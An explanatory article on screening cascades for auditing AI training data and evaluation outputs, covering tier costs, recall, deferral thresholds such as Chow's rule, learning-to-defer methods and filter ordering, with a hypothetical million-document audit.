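# Screening cascades for auditing AI training data and evaluation outputs

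## What a screening cascade is and why audits use one

A screening cascade is a sequence of checks for finding a small number of bad items in a large collection, usually ordered from the check that uses the fewest resources per item to the one that uses the most. The first check runs on everything. Each later check runs only on the items the previous one passed along, and a person often does the last check. Developers of AI systems have several collections that need this kind of search: the documents in a training set, the tasks in a benchmark, the answers that an automatic grader has marked, and the transcripts of AI agents' work.

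Such collections can run to millions of items, most of them fine, so reading them all is a poor use of money. A reviewer who earns $40 an hour and spends six minutes on each document costs $4 per document, or $4 million for a million documents. If two in every thousand are bad, the reviewer reads about 500 documents for each bad one. A strong language model is cheaper but still expensive at this scale. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, put the cost of labelling several million items with the best commercial models at five to six figures.

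Small classifiers cost far less than human review or generative models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same AI-written responses to look for hallucinations, meaning claims that are false, unsupported or inconsistent. Five were decision models, which pick one of a few preset verdicts and attach a probability to it instead of writing text. On the largest set, 2,675 responses with their source documents, the cheapest decision model cost $0.09 in total, or about $0.00003 per response, while the generative model gpt-6-sol cost $10.97, or about $0.004 per response. A $4 human review costs roughly a thousand times as much as gpt-6-sol and more than a hundred thousand times as much as the cheapest decision model.

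### Terms

An *item* is one unit under audit. A *defect* is what the audit looks for, such as banned content in a document, a broken test in a benchmark task or a wrong grade. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that have the defect. A *tier* is one stage of the cascade, which can be a keyword rule, a classifier, a language-model judge or a human reviewer.

An automated tier typically gives each item a *score*, often an estimate of the probability that the item is defective, and compares it with a *threshold*. If the score is below the threshold, the tier *clears* the item, which means the audit accepts it as sound and nobody looks at it again. If the score is above the threshold, the tier *defers* the item, sending it to the next tier, which costs more to run. A tier's *deferral rate* is the share of the items it receives that it defers.

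*Recall* is the share of all defects that a tier, or the whole cascade, catches. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are defective. Audits need both because plain accuracy means very little when defects are rare. If two items in a thousand are bad, a rule that clears everything is 99.8% accurate. Even balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on defective and sound items, can hide how errors divide between missed defects and false alarms. On the 2,675 responses just mentioned, Liu and colleagues found that the cheapest decision model and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. The decision model missed 31.5% of the hallucinations but flagged only 3.2% of the sound responses, while the generative model missed only 5.9% of the hallucinations but flagged 28.8% of the sound responses. This difference matters in a first tier because any defect it clears is missed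 for good.

Precision also depends strongly on prevalence. About 35% of those responses contained a hallucination, and at that prevalence the cheap model's error rates give a precision of about 92%. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.2%, precision drops to about 4%, because sound items now outnumber hallucinated ones by about 500 to 1. A classifier that looks trustworthy on a balanced test set may therefore produce mostly false alarms in a real audit. The later tiers separate those false alarms from the real problems.

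### One-sided and two-sided cascades

In a one-sided cascade, every tier before the last can only clear an item or defer it, so only the final tier can declare an item defective. In a two-sided cascade, earlier tiers can also *condemn* an item, which means declaring it defective without further review. A tier that can do this needs two thresholds. It clears items that score below the lower one, condemns those that score above the upper one, and defers the rest.

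Both designs have a long record in machine learning. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues note in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that early classifiers in computer vision cascades often reject negatives quickly, which is the one-sided pattern. They contrast this with the confidence-based cascade, which stops at the first model whose most likely answer has a high enough probability and uses that answer, whatever it is. The cascades that Liu and colleagues tested are two-sided in this sense. Each model returns "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated" with a probability. Confident verdicts stand in either direction, and a preset share of the least confident ones goes to the next model.

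The choice depends on how much harm a false accusation does. Deleting a sound document from a training set of millions does little damage, so an auditor may let a classifier reject documents on its own. Removing a valid task from a benchmark of 500, or reporting an agent for misconduct it did not commit, is a more serious mistake, so paying a person to confirm each case is easier to justify. One-sided cascades use reviewers' time to guard against false accusations, but they can still miss defects, because an early tier can clear a defective item for good.

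### An illustrative audit

The audit below is hypothetical. A developer wants to find banned content in 1,000,000 training documents, 2,000 of which contain it, a prevalence of 0.2%. The cascade is one-sided and has three tiers: a small classifier, a language-model judge and human review.

| Tier | Items in | Cost per item | Total cost | Defects in | Items passed on or confirmed | Defects among them | Precision |
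|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classifier | 1,000,000 | $0.0001 | $100 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 1,800 | 3.6% |
| 2. Language-model judge | 50,000 | $0.01 | $500 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 1,710 | 57% |
| 3. Human review | 3,000 | $4 | $12,000 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 | 100% |

We assume here that the human reviewers make no mistakes. According to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), many evaluations of deferral make the same assumption.

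The whole audit costs $12,600 and finds 1,710 of the 2,000 defects, a recall of 85.5%. Reviewing everything by hand would cost $4 million and, with perfect reviewers, find all 2,000. The cascade costs about $7 per defect found, and full review costs $2,000. For a developer with a fixed budget, random sampling is a fairer comparison. Spending the same $12,000 of human time on 3,000 documents drawn at random would find about six defects.

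Those ratios make the cascade look slightly better than it is, because the 290 documents it missed are still in the training set. Finding them by reading all 997,000 documents that the two automated tiers cleared would cost almost $4 million, or nearly $14,000 per defect. How much they matter depends on the type of defect, since a few hundred pages of spam are tolerable in most training sets but a few hundred documents with instructions for making a weapon may not be.

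### What the audit costs

Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the cost per item at the three tiers, and r₁ and r₂ for the deferral rates of tiers 1 and 2. Every item pays for tier 1. A share r₁ of the items also pays for tier 2, and a share r₁·r₂ pays for tier 3 as well. The average cost per item in the collection is therefore

cost per item = c₁ + r₁·c₂ + r₁·r₂·c₃

In the example, r₁ is 5% and r₂ is 6%, so the sum is $0.0001 + $0.0005 + $0.012 = $0.0126 per document, or $12,600 for a million documents. In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones (2004) used the same sum for a detector that finds faces in photographs, counting the image features each stage computes instead of dollars.

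Human review makes up 95% of this bill even though only 0.3% of the documents reach it. Doubling the classifier's price would add $100 to the cost of the audit. If the judge deferred 7% of its documents instead of 6%, reviewers would receive 500 more documents and the audit would cost $2,000 more. When the last tier is human review, an auditor who wants to save money should look at how many items reach it before looking at the price of the classifier.

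Each cost in the formula is an average over the items that reach that tier. Language model prices depend on length, so if a classifier tends to defer long transcripts, c₂ has to be the judge's average cost on long transcripts, and an average from a random sample will be too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which studies cascades that begin with a cheap decision model called Jev, adds Jev's cost to the deferred share of the second judge's total cost and calls the result "a linear estimate".

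The deferral rate also determines whether a cheap tier is worth having. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes two attempts to put a fast, small judge in front of a strong one. Li and colleagues reported that using a Jev-style model cut costs by 70–80% with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. Nandakishore tested another small judge, CLM-v0.1-8B, on six public benchmarks with a confidence threshold fixed in advance, and the cascade sent between 92.3% and 100% of the items to the strong judge. At those rates, the small judge can save at most 7.7% of the strong judge's bill, before subtracting its own cost. The guide attributes the result to the small judge's near-chance performance, which left almost no verdicts worth keeping.

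The same arithmetic can check published savings. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) reports that a cascade of two image classifiers emitted about a tenth as much carbon dioxide as the large network alone on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes. It also reports a deferral rate of 0.787 on the undegraded images. A cascade that sends 79% of its items to the large network should use at least 79% as much energy as the large network alone. The reported emissions and deferral rate are therefore hard to reconcile, unless the large network ran much less efficiently when the researchers measured it alone.

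### What the audit misses

A defect survives a one-sided cascade only if every tier keeps it. The recall of the whole is therefore the product of the tiers' recalls:

recall = (recall of tier 1) × (recall of tier 2) × (recall of tier 3)

In the example, the audit's recall is 0.90 × 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.855. The classifier clears 200 defective documents and the judge clears 90 more. Later tiers cannot recover the first 200, so the audit's recall cannot exceed that of tier 1. Even a flawless judge would raise the audit's recall only from 85.5% to 90%.

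Every stage of a long cascade needs very high recall, but it can pass many false positives. Viola and Jones give the example of a face detector with ten stages. If each stage keeps 99% of the faces that reach it, the whole cascade keeps about 90%. If each stage also wrongly passes 30% of the non-faces that reach it, only about six in a million get through all ten.

Multiplying the tiers' recalls gives the cascade's exact recall only if each tier's recall is measured on the defects that reach that tier. Viola and Jones attach this condition to their formula, and it is easy to overlook when a judge's recall comes from a separate test. Suppose the developer tests the language-model judge on all 2,000 defective documents. If the judge misses all 200 that the classifier missed, its recall on this test is 1,710 out of 2,000, or 85.5%. Multiplying by the classifier's 90% gives 77%, well below the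 cascade's true recall of 85.5%. If the judge catches all 200, its recall on the test is 95.5% and the product is 86%, which is nearly right. The size of the error depends on how many of the same documents both tiers miss.

Shared failures are common enough to take seriously, and the full title of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ends with "Wrong in the Same Places". They do limited harm in a one-sided cascade, because the audit can lose a defect only once. They do more damage in a two-sided cascade, where the point of deferring is often to have a better judge correct a doubtful verdict. The recall of a two-sided cascade is also no longer a simple product, because a defect that tier 1 condemns is already caught and never reaches tier 2. Instead, the auditor adds the defects condemned at each tier to those that the last tier confirms, then divides by all the defects in the collection.

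### Where the idea comes from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to decide predates the cascade. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, sought the machine that would read printed characters blurred by wear or noise with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and related the error rate to the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the version of the problem in which errors and rejections each carry a penalty. Rejected characters still have to be read, so a cascade passes them to another reader.

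Face detection researchers turned this idea into a working design with many stages. A face detector examines every position and scale in an image, some 50,000 sub-windows, of which at most a few dozen contain a face. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones observed that a simple classifier may be unable to reach a low overall error on this task, but can miss almost no faces if its designer accepts many false alarms. They called such a classifier a "pre-filter". An earlier system by Rowley and colleagues had already used a fast neural network to pick out candidate regions for a slower one. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) extended the idea to 38 stages with more than 6,000 features in total, and a sub-window rejected at any stage was not processed further.

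In the 2004 version of the Viola-Jones detector, the first stage computed two features and rejected about half of the non-faces while keeping close to 100% of the faces. The second used ten features and rejected 80% of the non-faces. On a test collection with 507 faces in 75 million sub-windows, the 2001 detector averaged about ten features per sub-window and ran about 15 times faster than an implementation of Rowley's system. Wang, in *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm*, calls the Viola-Jones detector the first real-time face detection system. When Viola and Jones compared a single classifier of 200 features with a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers, they found little difference in accuracy, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster. They also found that examples that survive the early stages are harder than typical ones, so later stages raise more false alarms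 at the same detection rate. The judge in the illustrative audit has the same difficulty, because the sound documents it receives already looked bad to a classifier.

Cascades of language models came two decades later, when developers began to pay for each query. In the typical arrangement, described in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a small model answers first, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the query to a larger model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, reported matching the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), FrugalGPT uses a small trained model to score each answer, a threshold to determine whether to stop, and an optimiser to select the order of the models and the thresholds. The paper also cites a FrugalGPT result in which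 the cascade matched GPT-4 on the HEADLINES benchmark at a fifth of the cost, so the 98% is better read as a best case than as a typical saving.

Language-model cascades pass a hard query to a stronger model, whereas most audits end with a person. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents in companies, traces these cascades back to detection cascades and notes this difference. When the last step is human, each escalation takes reviewer effort, and the reliability of the whole system depends on the quality of the review.

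## Deciding when an item is worth passing to a costlier reviewer

Every deferral costs money, and which items are worth deferring depends on the goal of the audit. If the goal is to remove defects, reviewers should read the items where a closer look is most likely to change the decision, such as the 3,000 documents that the language-model judge deferred in the illustrative audit. If the goal is to estimate how many defects the collection contains, the auditor needs a random sample instead, because the cascade selected those 3,000 documents for looking bad. If the goal is to certify that few defects remain, the random sample has to come from the cleared items. In the example, 290 of the 997,000 cleared documents are defective, so a reviewer who read 3,000 of them would find about one. Such a review would do little to remove defects, but it would provide useful evidence that few are left.

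The rest of this section is about finding and removing defects.

### Chow's rule

The simplest case has one automated tier followed by a reviewer who is never wrong. Suppose the classifier gives a document a probability p of being defective, and suppose for now that its calibration is good enough to take p at face value. The auditor can clear the document and risk leaving a defect in the collection, remove it and risk losing a sound document, or pay for a review and get the right answer. Say a missed defect costs $400, a wrongly removed document costs $20 and a review costs $4. The expected costs are then:

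| Probability of a defect | Clear: $400 × p | Remove: $20 × (1 − p) | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.00 | $19.90 | $4.00 | Clear |
| 5% | $20.00 | $19.00 | $4.00 | Review |
| 50% | $200.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 | Review |
| 95% | $380.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | Remove |

Clearing is cheaper than review when 400p is less than 4, which means p is below 1%. Removing is cheaper than review when 20(1 − p) is less than 4, which means p is above 80%. The auditor should defer everything in between. Writing M for the cost of a missed defect, W for the cost of a wrongful removal and c for the cost of a review, the rule is

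defer when c/M < p < 1 − c/W

This is Chow's rule for two kinds of error with different costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form, which is to reject an item (here, pass it to the reviewer) when the best available decision has a higher expected cost than rejecting it. With the prices above, no document is worth a review that costs more than about $19. The expected cost of the best decision is highest when p is about 4.8%, where clearing and removing the document both cost $19.05 on average.

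Many accounts of the rule assign the same cost to both errors. In the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the classifier rejects when p lies between c and 1 − c. If a review cost $4 and either error cost $20, c would be 0.2, and the auditor would defer items with a defect probability between 20% and 80%. Raising the cost of a missed defect to $400 lowers the bottom threshold from 20% to 1%. A symmetric confidence rule omits this adjustment. If a document has an 8% chance of containing banned content, the classifier is 92% confident that it is sound. A cascade that accepts every verdict above 90% confidence will clear the document at an expected cost of $32, when a $4 review would have settled the question.

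The same paper points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold p falls. Once p is above 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. The classifier's probabilities therefore need to be most accurate around 1% and 80%.

A one-sided cascade is equivalent to setting W so high that the upper threshold reaches 100%. If wrongly removing a benchmark task cost $4,000, a $4 review would be worthwhile for any task with a p between 1% and 99.9%. The extra expense of a one-sided cascade is small when wrongful removals are cheap. For a document with a 95% chance of being defective, a review costs $3 more than the expected cost of removing the document unread.

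### Working from a budget instead of a price

Few audit teams can say how much harm a missed defect does, but most know how many items their reviewers can read. Starting from either quantity leads to the same family of rules for deciding which items to pass to the next reviewer.

Without a review, the auditor takes the automatic action with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of 400p and 20(1 − p). A perfect review saves that entire loss. If reviewers have time for 3,000 documents, they should read the 3,000 with the largest savings, because swapping any of them for a document with a smaller saving would make the audit worse. The smallest saving among those 3,000 is then the cutoff for sending a document to review.

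| Saving on the last document reviewed | Review when p is between |
|---|---|
| $2 | 0.5% and 90% |
| $4 | 1% and 80% |
| $8 | 2% and 60% |
| $16 | 4% and 20% |

A smaller budget moves both thresholds inward. An auditor can also check a threshold chosen for convenience by calculating the cost of a missed defect that it implies. In a one-sided audit with $4 reviews, a team that reviews only documents with more than a 2% chance of a defect is acting as though a missed defect costs $200. If that figure seems too low to the people who commissioned the audit, the team needs more reviewers.

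Jitkrittum and colleagues establish the same link for cascades. Under mild conditions on the data, every cap on the deferral rate corresponds to some penalty per deferral that produces the same best rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that, in three versions of the single-classifier problem, the best strategy is to accept items whose expected loss is below some threshold and reject those above it. In the first version, each rejection carries a penalty. In the second, the classifier must decide as many items as possible while keeping its average error below a target. In the third, it must decide at least a set share of items with as few errors as possible.

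When the auditor starts from an error target, the threshold is usually looser than the target. Suppose at most 0.1% of cleared documents may be defective. The auditor can still clear some documents with a p above 0.1%, because most cleared documents have a much lower p and bring the average down.

If a judge grades documents from 1 to 10, the budget may run out at a grade shared by 2,000 documents, with room for only 500 of them. The proof handles such ties by choosing at random among the items exactly on the threshold. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that ties in their models' confidence could make the actual deferral rates differ from the rates they had set.

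An auditor with a review budget still has to know how bad a missed defect is compared with a wrongful removal. *MOBA* (2019) describes two models for deciding when to reject an item, which here means passing it to the costlier reviewer. The full model requires the losses from correct decisions, errors and rejections, while a model by Pietraszek requires only the losses from errors and a cap on rejections.

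### When the next tier also makes mistakes

Chow's rule assumes that whoever receives the item gets it right. Language-model judges often get it wrong, and so do people. For a cascade of two fixed classifiers, Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best possible rule:

defer when (chance that tier 2 is right) − (chance that tier 1 is right) > c

Both chances refer to the particular item, and c is the cost of asking tier 2 divided by the cost of an error. If a wrong verdict costs $20 and a second opinion costs $1, c is 0.05, so asking tier 2 is worthwhile only if it is more than five percentage points more likely than tier 1 to be right.

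The rule uses a difference because a second opinion can correct a wrong tier 1 verdict or overturn a right one. If both tiers would give the same verdict, the auditor pays the fee for no benefit. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests a cascade that starts with the decision model Jev, makes the related point that a stronger judge is worth paying for only on items the first judge gets wrong. The second judge in that cascade doesn't see Jev's verdict. Seeing it would give the second judge more information, but would also make its errors depend on Jev's.

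Small mistakes in applying the rule cause small losses. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong deferral decision equals the gap between the expected gain and the price. If tier 2 is six points more likely to be right and the price is five points, failing to defer loses one point, or $0.20 when an error costs $20.

With unequal error costs and more tiers, the auditor can make the same comparison in dollars. In the illustrative audit, the judge costs $0.01 per document. It passes 95% of the defective documents and about 2.7% of the sound ones to a $4 reviewer, and it clears the other 5% of the defective documents, which then cost $400 each. Assuming these rates hold for every document, sending one with probability p to the judge costs

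$0.01 + $4 × [0.95p + 0.027(1 − p)] + $400 × 0.05p ≈ $0.12 + $23.7p

Clearing a document costs $400p, where p is the probability that it is defective. This equals the cost of passing it on when p is about 0.03%, so the classifier should clear a document only below that level. This threshold is about a thirtieth of the 1% that applies when the next tier is a person. In the example, 0.02% of the documents the classifier cleared are defective, and the rate is probably higher among those nearest its threshold. At these prices, the classifier probably clears too many documents. The 290 missed defects would cost $116,000, compared with $12,600 for the audit.

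A tier with poor accuracy can still be worth its fee if its errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecast may be worthless to a buyer who has to use it unchanged, but a bargain for one who can subtract the bias. The paper's method learns whether to buy an answer and how to correct it at the same time. On four test streams, its total cost, fees included, was lower than that of seven methods that used the purchased answers unchanged. Something similar could help with an automatic grader that consistently marks essays ten points too low. But the method receives the true outcome after every decision, while an auditor learns the truth only about items that a trusted reviewer has read.

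### Low confidence as a stand-in

The two-tier rule is hard to apply in practice because the auditor has to know how likely tier 2 is to be right about an item before sending it there. Confidence-based cascades avoid this problem by using only tier 1's confidence.

Deferring the items the first tier is least confident about works when the second tier has the same error rate on every kind of item. Suppose the second tier is always 95% likely to be right, while the first tier is 60% likely to be right about one item and 85% about another. Deferring raises the chance of a correct answer by 35 percentage points on the first item and 10 on the second, so ranking items by low confidence gives the same order as ranking them by gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that whenever the two orders agree, the confidence rule performs as well as the best possible rule at every deferral rate. A perfect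 reviewer also meets this condition, because its error rate is zero on every item.

The shortcut also requires tier 1's confidence to be lower, on average, for the items it gets wrong. *System Switch* (2026) tests this by sending the least confident decisions of several fast models to a slower reasoning model, then comparing the results with those from sending the same share at random. Choosing by confidence did better only for the fast models whose confidence was informative. It did no better than random choice for the two most accurate models among those used without task-specific training. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy alone whether it will make a good first tier.

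In the same experiments, a second tier could be useful without being very accurate overall. The language model Gemma 4 alone answered only half of the questions correctly, partly because it failed to finish its reasoning on a third of them. One fast model that deferred 30% of its decisions to Gemma 4 still reached 67% accuracy, 13 points more than with random deferral. A second fast model, trained for the task, never gained from deferring to a weaker reasoner.

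Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their hallucination tests, where each cascade started with its most accurate model. For three types of hallucination, balanced accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20–30% of the responses and eventually fell at higher rates. For another type, the cascade did worse than the first model alone at every deferral rate they tried. So deferring more items is not a safe default when the next tier is another model.

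### Where the stand-in fails

For example, an audit might check two graded benchmark answers when a wrong verdict costs $20 and a second opinion costs $1. Answer A responds to a question so ambiguous that neither the first reviewer nor the costlier one can judge it better than chance. Answer B is clear but technical.

| | Tier 1 right | Tier 2 right | Expected saving from tier 2 | Net of the $1 fee |
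|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 50% | 50% | $0.00 | −$1.00 |
| Answer B | 80% | 97% | $3.40 | +$2.40 |

A cascade that defers whenever confidence is below 75% sends A to tier 2 and keeps B, when it should do the opposite. If the tiers err independently, sending 1,000 answers like A to tier 2 would cost $1,000, correct about 250 wrong verdicts, and make about 250 right ones wrong.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations that produce cases like this and test each with image classifiers. Noisy labels are the closest match to answer A. The researchers randomly labeled the training images of 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Neither the small network nor the larger one could then do better than chance on those classes, so the confidence rule wasted deferrals on them. The equivalent in an audit is an item on which qualified reviewers would disagree. If the guidelines do not settle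 whether a benchmark task is broken, another paid opinion will not either, and the money is better spent on clearer guidelines.

A specialist second tier causes a different kind of waste. In the researchers' test, a general image classifier deferred to a larger network trained on every dog picture in ImageNet and a varying share of the other pictures. When the larger network had seen all the other pictures, taking its confidence into account made little difference. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, a deferral rule that used its confidence did much better than one that ignored it, because it sent the dog pictures to the larger network and left the rest with the general classifier. An auditor faces the same situation with a judge tuned to recognise instructions for making weapons, or a reviewer who reads English but not Thai. The first tier may be least confident about Thai documents,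 but sending them to that reviewer achieves nothing.

The remaining case is distribution shift, where the items under audit differ from those used in training. The researchers trained two networks on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 500 images each and others only 50, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, but the small network's confidence poorly predicted where the larger one would help.

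*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for items whose correct label is unclear, from novelty rejection, for items unlike those in the training data. A single confidence score does not separate the two, which matters because a better-informed second tier can often help with novel items but may be no better than the first on ambiguous ones.

One remedy is to fit a separate deferral rule after both tiers are in place. The auditor runs both tiers on a labelled sample and scores each item +1 if only tier 2 was right, −1 if only tier 1 was right and 0 otherwise. A small model is then trained to predict this score from tier 1's output, and the cascade defers an item when the prediction exceeds c. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that such rules beat deferring on confidence alone in all three situations, but that they can overfit. When they used a specialist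 dog model trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, a small network trained to predict the score did well on its training data but failed to generalise.

The image classifiers in these tests output a probability for every class, which is enough to show that a picture probably contains a dog. In an audit, a defect classifier usually outputs one number, which can be the same for a document in Thai as for one in English, so the deferral rule will need other information, such as the document's language, source or length.

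### Learning when to defer

Developers can train a classifier and its deferral rule together instead of adding the rule afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this *learning to defer*. Their training objective counts the model's errors on the items it classifies and the reviewer's errors on the items it passes on. If the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every item, the method reduces to ordinary rejection, with a fixed penalty for each item passed on. Otherwise the two methods differ, as in their example of a model that screens for melanoma. The model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should classify them itself.

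Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turn the problem into ordinary classification by adding "defer" to the list of possible labels. During training, the true label always counts as correct, and "defer" also counts as correct on items that the expert got right. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the two-tier rule with a review price of zero, which defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

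Joint training helps most when the model is small or data are scarce, because the classifier can concentrate on the items that the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was perfect on five of ten image classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for separate training, in which one model estimates the classifier's reliability, another estimates the expert's, and the system compares the two. The advantage was much smaller when the task was closer to a content audit and involved sorting 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. With a simulated expert who was less reliable on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.9% accuracy and separate training 92.4%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

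Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much work the expert does. On images labelled by ordinary people, Mozannar and Sontag's best method reached 96.3% accuracy and sent 48% of the images to the human. The method that compares confidences reached 95.1% and sent 21%. For an audit that pays $4 per review, the extra 1.2 points would raise the cost of review from $84 to $192 per 100 images.

The larger obstacle is the training data, because each item needs both a true label and the expert's own answer. The expert's answer cannot serve as the true label, since the method has to learn where the expert is wrong. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) points out that with several experts, the standard method requires every expert to label the whole training set. For the illustrative audit, having three reviewers each read the same 10,000 random documents would cost $120,000,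 almost ten times the cost of the audit. At a prevalence of 0.2%, those documents would contain about 20 defects, too few to learn much about which defects each reviewer misses.

Several papers from 2025 try to reduce the number of labels each expert must provide. Nguyen and colleagues let each expert label only part of the data. Their method estimates the missing labels from a model of each expert, updates the models with those estimates, and repeats. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a few past decisions by each expert to generate synthetic labels for the rest, and reports results close to those from a full set of real labels. Its ten experts were simulated, each perfect on a fixed set of classes, and human reviewers are probably harder to predict.

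*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for choosing which expert answers to request during training. For each training item, the algorithm picks one expert at random. It then measures how much all the deferral rules that still fit the data reasonably well disagree about sending the item to that expert. The more they disagree, the more likely the algorithm is to query the expert. Answers that it had only a small chance of requesting get more weight, so that the sample still represents the whole training set. On ten standard datasets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of the usual method with less than 40% of the expert queries.

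Part of that saving comes from the design, because the algorithm never asks more than one expert about an item. This limits it to 50% of the usual queries with two experts and 4% with 26. On the two-class datasets, which had two experts each, it used roughly 35–40%, and the drop from 50% to that level comes from choosing the queries well. The experts were again simulated, and each was perfect on one class and guessed on the others.

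DeSalvo and colleagues also assume that the true label of every training item is already known. That suits a company with years of resolved cases, but an auditor looking for rare defects usually has to pay for those labels. In the illustrative audit, where the classifier passes documents to a language-model judge, running the judge on 10,000 documents costs $100, while getting one human label for each document costs $40,000.

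## Choosing the tiers and the order in which they run

The deferral rules above take the tiers as fixed, but an auditor building a cascade first has to choose which checks to include and in what order to run them. Both choices depend on how many items each check *settles*, meaning clears or condemns without passing them to a later tier. A tier with deferral rate r settles a share 1 − r of the items it receives.

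### When a screen pays for itself

Suppose an audit sends every item to a check that costs c₂, and the auditor is thinking of putting a cheaper screen in front of it. The screen costs c₁ and defers a share r₁ of the items. Without the screen, each item costs c₂. With it, each item costs c₁ + r₁·c₂ on average. The screen saves money when

c₁ < (1 − r₁)·c₂

A screen saves money only if the share of items it settles is larger than the ratio of its price to the next tier's price. A screen that costs a tenth as much as the next tier must settle more than 10% of the items. The classifier in the illustrative audit costs a hundredth as much as the judge and settles 95% of the documents, well above the 1% it needs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends checking this share regularly, because it can fall as the incoming items change, and a cascade that saved money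 at launch can start to lose money.

The test is easier to pass when the second tier can reuse the first tier's work. *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (2015) describes cascades in which the second stage adds small classifiers to the first stage's total instead of starting again. A deferred item then costs c₂ in total instead of c₁ + c₂, so any screen that is cheaper than the second tier and settles some items saves money.

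The test compares only two neighbouring tiers, which can be misleading in a longer cascade. *Smart Model Routing* gives an example with three models that cost 1, 2 and 100 per query, in which the first model settles no queries. Removing it lowers the average cost from 4 to 3, as the test predicts, but even the full cascade costs far less than sending every query to the third model.

A tier can also fail the test and still be worth keeping, because settling an item early may avoid several later calls. With the same three prices, suppose the first model settles 40% of the queries and the second settles the other 60%, but the second would send the first model's 40% on to the third if it received them. The first model costs 1 and saves only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 at the second, so it fails. Yet removing it would raise the average cost from 2.2 to 42. In a longer cascade, the auditor should compare c₁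 with everything the later tiers would have spent on the items that the first tier settles.

The auditor also has to weigh a screen's saving against the defects it misses. In the illustrative audit, the classifier clears 200 defective documents. If the judge's 95% recall held for those documents, the judge would have caught 190 of them. At the earlier price of $400 per missed defect, missing those 190 costs $76,000. The classifier's saving depends on how many false alarms the judge would raise among the 949,800 sound documents that the classifier clears, since each false alarm leads to a $4 review.

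| Judge's false alarms among those sound documents | Audit cost without the classifier | Saving from the classifier | Saving minus the $76,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $22,800 | $10,200 | −$65,800 |
| 1% | $60,800 | $48,200 | −$27,800 |
| 2.7% | $124,400 | $111,800 | +$35,800 |

The judge wrongly forwards 2.7% of the sound documents that the classifier flags. This rate is probably lower for documents that the classifier clears, and if it is below about 1.7%, the defects that the classifier misses cost more than the classifier saves. Running the judge on 10,000 random cleared documents would cost $100 and give a good estimate of the rate. If the rate is that low, the auditor can remove the classifier or change its threshold so that it clears fewer documents.

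### The order of independent filters

When several automated checks are worth running, starting with the cheapest is not always best. Suppose filter A costs a per item and settles a share s of the items, while filter B costs b and settles a share t. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that B settles the same share of the items A leaves behind as it does of the whole collection. The average costs of the two orders are:

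A first: a + (1 − s)·b

B first: b + (1 − t)·a

Running A first is cheaper when t·a is less than s·b, which is the same as

a/s < b/t

Each side is a filter's cost per item screened divided by the share of items it settles. The same comparison applies to any two adjacent filters in a longer sequence. Swapping them changes neither the number of items that reach the pair nor the share that remains after both have run, (1 − s)(1 − t), so the cost of every other filter stays the same. If a filter with a higher ratio runs just before one with a lower ratio, swapping them saves money. The cheapest sequence therefore runs the filters in increasing order of this ratio.

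For example, suppose tier A costs 1 unit per item and settles 20% of the items it sees, while tier B costs 3 units and settles 90%. The ratio of cost to fraction settled is 5 for A and about 3.3 for B, so B should go first even though it costs three times as much. The average cost per item is 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1 units with B first and 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 units with A first.

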